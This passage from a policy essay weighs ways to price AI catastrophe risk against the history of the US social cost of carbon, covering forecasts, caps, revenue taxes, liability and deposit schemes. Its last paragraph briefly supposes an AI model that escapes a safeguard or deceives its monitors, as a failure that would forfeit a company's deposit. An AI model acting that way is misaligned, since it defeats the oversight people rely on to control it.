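Accuracy is the hardest quality to judge in an AI damage price. A price based on a 3% risk of catastrophe might be exactly right, but no test available today could show that. Researchers can at least check parts of the carbon price, such as its estimates of deaths in hot years, and correct the parts that are wrong.

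The more defensible choices there are between the evidence and a price, the easier the price is to manipulate. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, gives an example in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020). After 2017 the government kept the same economic models but counted only damage inside the United States and changed the discount rates. GAO compared the old and new values at the same 3% discount rate and found that the value for a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7, so the choice of whose damage to count explains the whole difference.

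An official who wanted a low carbon price could have tried to use an ECS of 1°C instead, but would have had to explain away the evidence from clouds, thermometers and ancient climates. Changing the scope was easier because the argument over scope is about ethics and foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that supporters of a global figure argue that other countries may cut their own emissions in return, while others doubt that they would.

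A price on AI catastrophe would leave more room for such choices. Using superforecasters' estimates instead of AI experts' would cut it to about an eighth, and in the essay's simulations, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cut the probability to a sixth. Counting only American deaths would cut the price to about one twenty-fourth, if every death has the same value. Each choice has respectable defenders. A government that made all three could lower the price by a factor of about a thousand without misreporting any forecast, and an alarmed government could raise it by making the opposite choices.

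A law could limit this by naming the panel, the wording of the question and the formula for combining forecasts before anyone submits one. But forecasters who know that their answers will set a tax have a reason to skew them, particularly if they work for a company that would pay it. Using AI forecasters doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AIRO's first forecasts came from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be among the companies paying the most tax.

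Fixed rules would make the price harder to manipulate but no more accurate. If the panel's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would keep that error in the price.

### What happened to the official US carbon price

Lawsuits and elections have shown how much a physical anchor protects the carbon price. EPA began using the SCC after a federal court ruling on fuel efficiency standards in 2008, and a working group of agencies published common estimates in 2010. The official value for a tonne emitted in 2020 then changed with each new president.

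| Period | Central value | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | $50 | Worldwide | 3% |
| 2017 to early 2021 | $7 | United States only | 3% |
| From 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| EPA, from late 2023 | $190 | Worldwide | 2% |
| Since 2025 | None | – | – |

The first two values are in 2018 dollars and the next two in 2020 dollars, which makes little difference here. In the second period the government also used a 7% discount rate, which lowered the value to about $1, according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). The $51 was the old estimate adjusted for inflation.

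The highest value in the table is 27 times the lowest. Over the same years, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for ECS, and its centre stayed at about 3°C. Bengio and colleagues were already calling the US values "largely erratic" in 2022.

Some of the change in the price came from better evidence. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the working group's value at a 2.5% discount rate was $89, and EPA's new models gave $140 at the same starting rate, an increase of 57%. Part of this increase arose because EPA's rates also decline over time. Lowering the starting rate to 2% then raised the value to $230, as the table in Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* shows. The new research therefore changed the value less than the choice of discount rate did, and much less than the earlier decision to ignore damage abroad.

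The best-researched value in the table lasted little more than a year. In slides for Vermont's climate council, EPA (2024) quoted peer reviewers who called its new estimates "a huge advance". In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. A White House memo of May 2025 confirmed that the government no longer maintains a uniform value, and Clark told agencies to expect "few to none" cases where they would need one. If appeals courts rule that a law requires money values, agencies are to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means not following the ruling in other cases.

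A month after the memo, EPA proposed to repeal its limits on carbon pollution from power plants, with an economic analysis that put no value on the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). EPA itself had explained in 2023 that omitting a kind of damage from an analysis implicitly values it at zero.

Opponents of the price used its uncertainty as an argument against it. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, objects that the underlying models are highly sensitive to their assumptions. Clark's memo lists eight uncertainties, most of them outside climate physics, such as economic growth, population, technology and discounting. One is whether emissions are changing the climate at all, but the memo gives no alternative estimate of ECS.

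In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026) puts the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. EPA based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act and considered it unnecessary to settle the scientific questions, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that an earlier draft had relied on criticism of the science, but the final repeal did not. EPA has since moved to undo other greenhouse gas rules, and Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reports that it isn't yet clear whether the courts will accept a complete retreat.

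A well-supported value for ECS therefore didn't secure a stable price. It may still have helped, since we can't tell from one country's history what would have happened to a carbon price with no basis in physics. But an AI price would be harder to defend, because Clark's complaint about balancing "highly uncertain dollar figures" against more concrete costs would apply to it more strongly, and its defenders would have no independent evidence for the most important number.

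### Publishing a range

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends publishing a range instead of a single probability. Someone must still decide which probabilities are reasonable enough to include. A range works well when every probability in it leads to the same decision. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. The rule is worth $2,500 a person if the risk is 0.25% and $120,000 if it is 12%. If it costs $1,000 a person, everybody whose estimate falls within that range should support it, but if it costs $5,000, they will disagree.

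Companies have to pay a definite amount, so a tax can't be a range. When the top of a range of estimates is 48 times the bottom, whoever sets the rate has nearly as much freedom as they would with no estimates. Published ranges can also be narrower than the real uncertainty. EPA's range of $120 to $340, for example, reflects only the choice of discount rate, because EPA averaged over its damage functions and reported expected values.

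### Setting a floor

A more ambitious idea is to find a minimum that even people with low estimates would accept. Jones comes close to this position. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", he told Gilson (2026), though he couldn't say exactly what it was. Gilson reports that Jones's suggested minimum for the United States is 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

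Low estimates of the risk don't support that floor in Jones's own model. At the model's baseline values, optimal spending is zero if the risk of extinction by 2050 is 0.03%, the superforecasters' estimate.

A floor for a tax is easier to defend than a floor for spending, because a tax charges for harm and doesn't depend on whether spending can reduce the risk. Even a 0.03% risk represents a harm of $3,000 a person, or about $1 trillion across the US population. To turn that into a tax rate, officials would need a lower limit on how much each unit of AI activity adds to the risk. They would also have to be confident that the tax wouldn't make things worse, for instance by leading companies to cut spending on safety. If they could establish both, the main objection would be that the floor is too low. A tax based on the superforecasters' 0.38% would cover only an eighth of the harm that the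 AI experts expect.

### Choosing a risk limit

Some governments price carbon without estimating its damage. Bengio and colleagues explain that the UK and the EU limit emissions and let companies trade permits, so that the price is whatever it takes to stay within the limit. They did this partly because the social cost of carbon is hard to calculate and governments were uneasy about relying on a single number. The objection is that such a price doesn't make polluters liable for the harm they do, even in theory. In practice, carbon markets have also had pricing problems, partly because green energy subsidies affected them unexpectedly.

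For AI, a government could decide to tolerate, say, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decade, and issue permits for computing power accordingly. Such a system is not hard to design. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes systems in which each company receives permits for a share of its past use, or for an amount that depends on its output and an efficiency standard, though the aim is to save energy. The nearest equivalent from people worried about catastrophe is Pachocki's proposal for limits based on perplexity, which does not include trading.

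With a limit instead of a price, the number of permits still depends on the disputed probability. Suppose the risk is proportional to the number of large training runs. Someone who thinks 1,000 runs carry a 3% risk would allow 33 under the 0.1% limit, while someone who thinks they carry a 0.38% risk would allow 263.

Climate scientists can do better because a temperature limit relies on the part of the calculation they know best. The concentration of carbon dioxide that would eventually cause 2°C of warming is

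280 × 2^(2/ECS) parts per million.

To limit long-run warming to 2°C, CO2 must stay below 488 ppm if equilibrium climate sensitivity is 2.5°C, or 396 ppm if it is 4°C. These limits differ by less than a quarter, but the air already holds about 420 ppm, so the difference decides whether any room is left. A limit on warming lets governments skip the damage function, the weakest part of the carbon price. A limit on AI risk would let them skip only the value of the loss, which is the easier part if everyone would die, and they would still have to estimate how risk responds to AI activity.

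A cap has an advantage over a tax if danger jumps at some level of capability. A tax that is slightly too low might let companies cross that level, whereas a cap set below it would hold however much they were willing to pay. Officials would need to know roughly where the jump occurs, but not the probability of catastrophe beyond it.

### Taxing AI for other reasons

A tax meant to raise money does not depend on a probability of catastrophe. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing the tokens that AI systems process because AI could harm public finances. Companies that use AI may employ fewer people, and multinational AI companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. Both could reduce government revenue. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

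Faivre and Cen add that a tax can compensate people harmed by AI and pay for its regulators. Suppose a government wants $2 billion a year for oversight. The leading AI companies now have revenues of more than $100 billion a year, so a 2% tax on that revenue would be enough. Officials could justify the rate by pointing to the oversight budget, without having to forecast the risk of catastrophe.

The idea already has political support. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Jones's idea of a GPU tax to fund safety research is similar.

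Such a tax might last longer than a price that depends on an agency's estimate. President Trump criticised the SCC in his order for having no basis in legislation, and he could remove it without asking Congress. Only Congress could repeal a tax it had passed. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass a tax by simple majority through the budget process, whereas most other AI laws would need more votes.

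The main objection is that the tax rate doesn't depend on the danger. A token tax charges the same for a million tokens of homework help as for a million tokens of work on a virus, and a tax on sales misses systems that companies use only internally. Companies may also move their computing to places with lower taxes, and Faivre and Cen acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to separate AI from other computing. A revenue tax can pay for people to monitor dangerous systems, but it gives companies little reason to build fewer of them.

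### Liability and insurance

Courts can make companies pay for harm after it happens, when nobody has to forecast it. For ordinary accidents this may work better than a tax, because the payment depends on real losses. Companies would buy insurance against lawsuits, and insurers would charge riskier companies higher premiums.

Bengio and colleagues worked out a version of this for carbon. A polluter pays today's best estimate of the SCC. Each year, the government revises the estimate using new evidence about climate damage and settles the difference for past emissions. Polluters can pay an insurer to take on this obligation when they emit. For example, a company might pay $100 for a tonne and give an insurer another $20 to cover later adjustments. If the estimate rises to $150, the insurer owes the extra $50. Insurers that predict damage badly lose money, which gives them a reason to improve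 their models.

The scheme works because climate damage arrives gradually and each year's losses help predict the next year's. If AI carried a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 50 years. Adjusting the price to observed damage would push it towards zero for as long as no catastrophe occurred, and if one then caused extinction, nobody would be left to collect payment.

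An insurer covering AI catastrophes needs the same missing information as a tax authority. *Dark Speculation* starts from a simple insurance model in which the expected yearly loss is the frequency of events times the average loss from each, and insurers would have to estimate both. Bengio and colleagues note that even climate catastrophes are hard to insure, because they hit many regions and kinds of property at once. Insurers also tend to use similar models, so a shared mistake could bankrupt several of them together.

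*AI Cap-and-Trade* briefly suggests a deposit instead. A company would pay a sum when it develops a model and get it back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. The expected charge is the deposit times the chance of losing it, so a $1 billion deposit with a 5% chance of forfeit costs a company $50 million on average, before interest. Regulators wouldn't have to estimate that chance, because each company would have its own reasons to work it out and reduce it. They would, however, have to choose which failures count. If only a catastrophe counted, the deposit would give companies little incentive beyond their fear of the catastrophe itself. The incentive would be stronger if a company also lost the money when its model escaped a safeguard or deceived its monitors, but to match the deposit to the harm, somebody would still have to estimate how much more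 likely such a failure makes a catastrophe.
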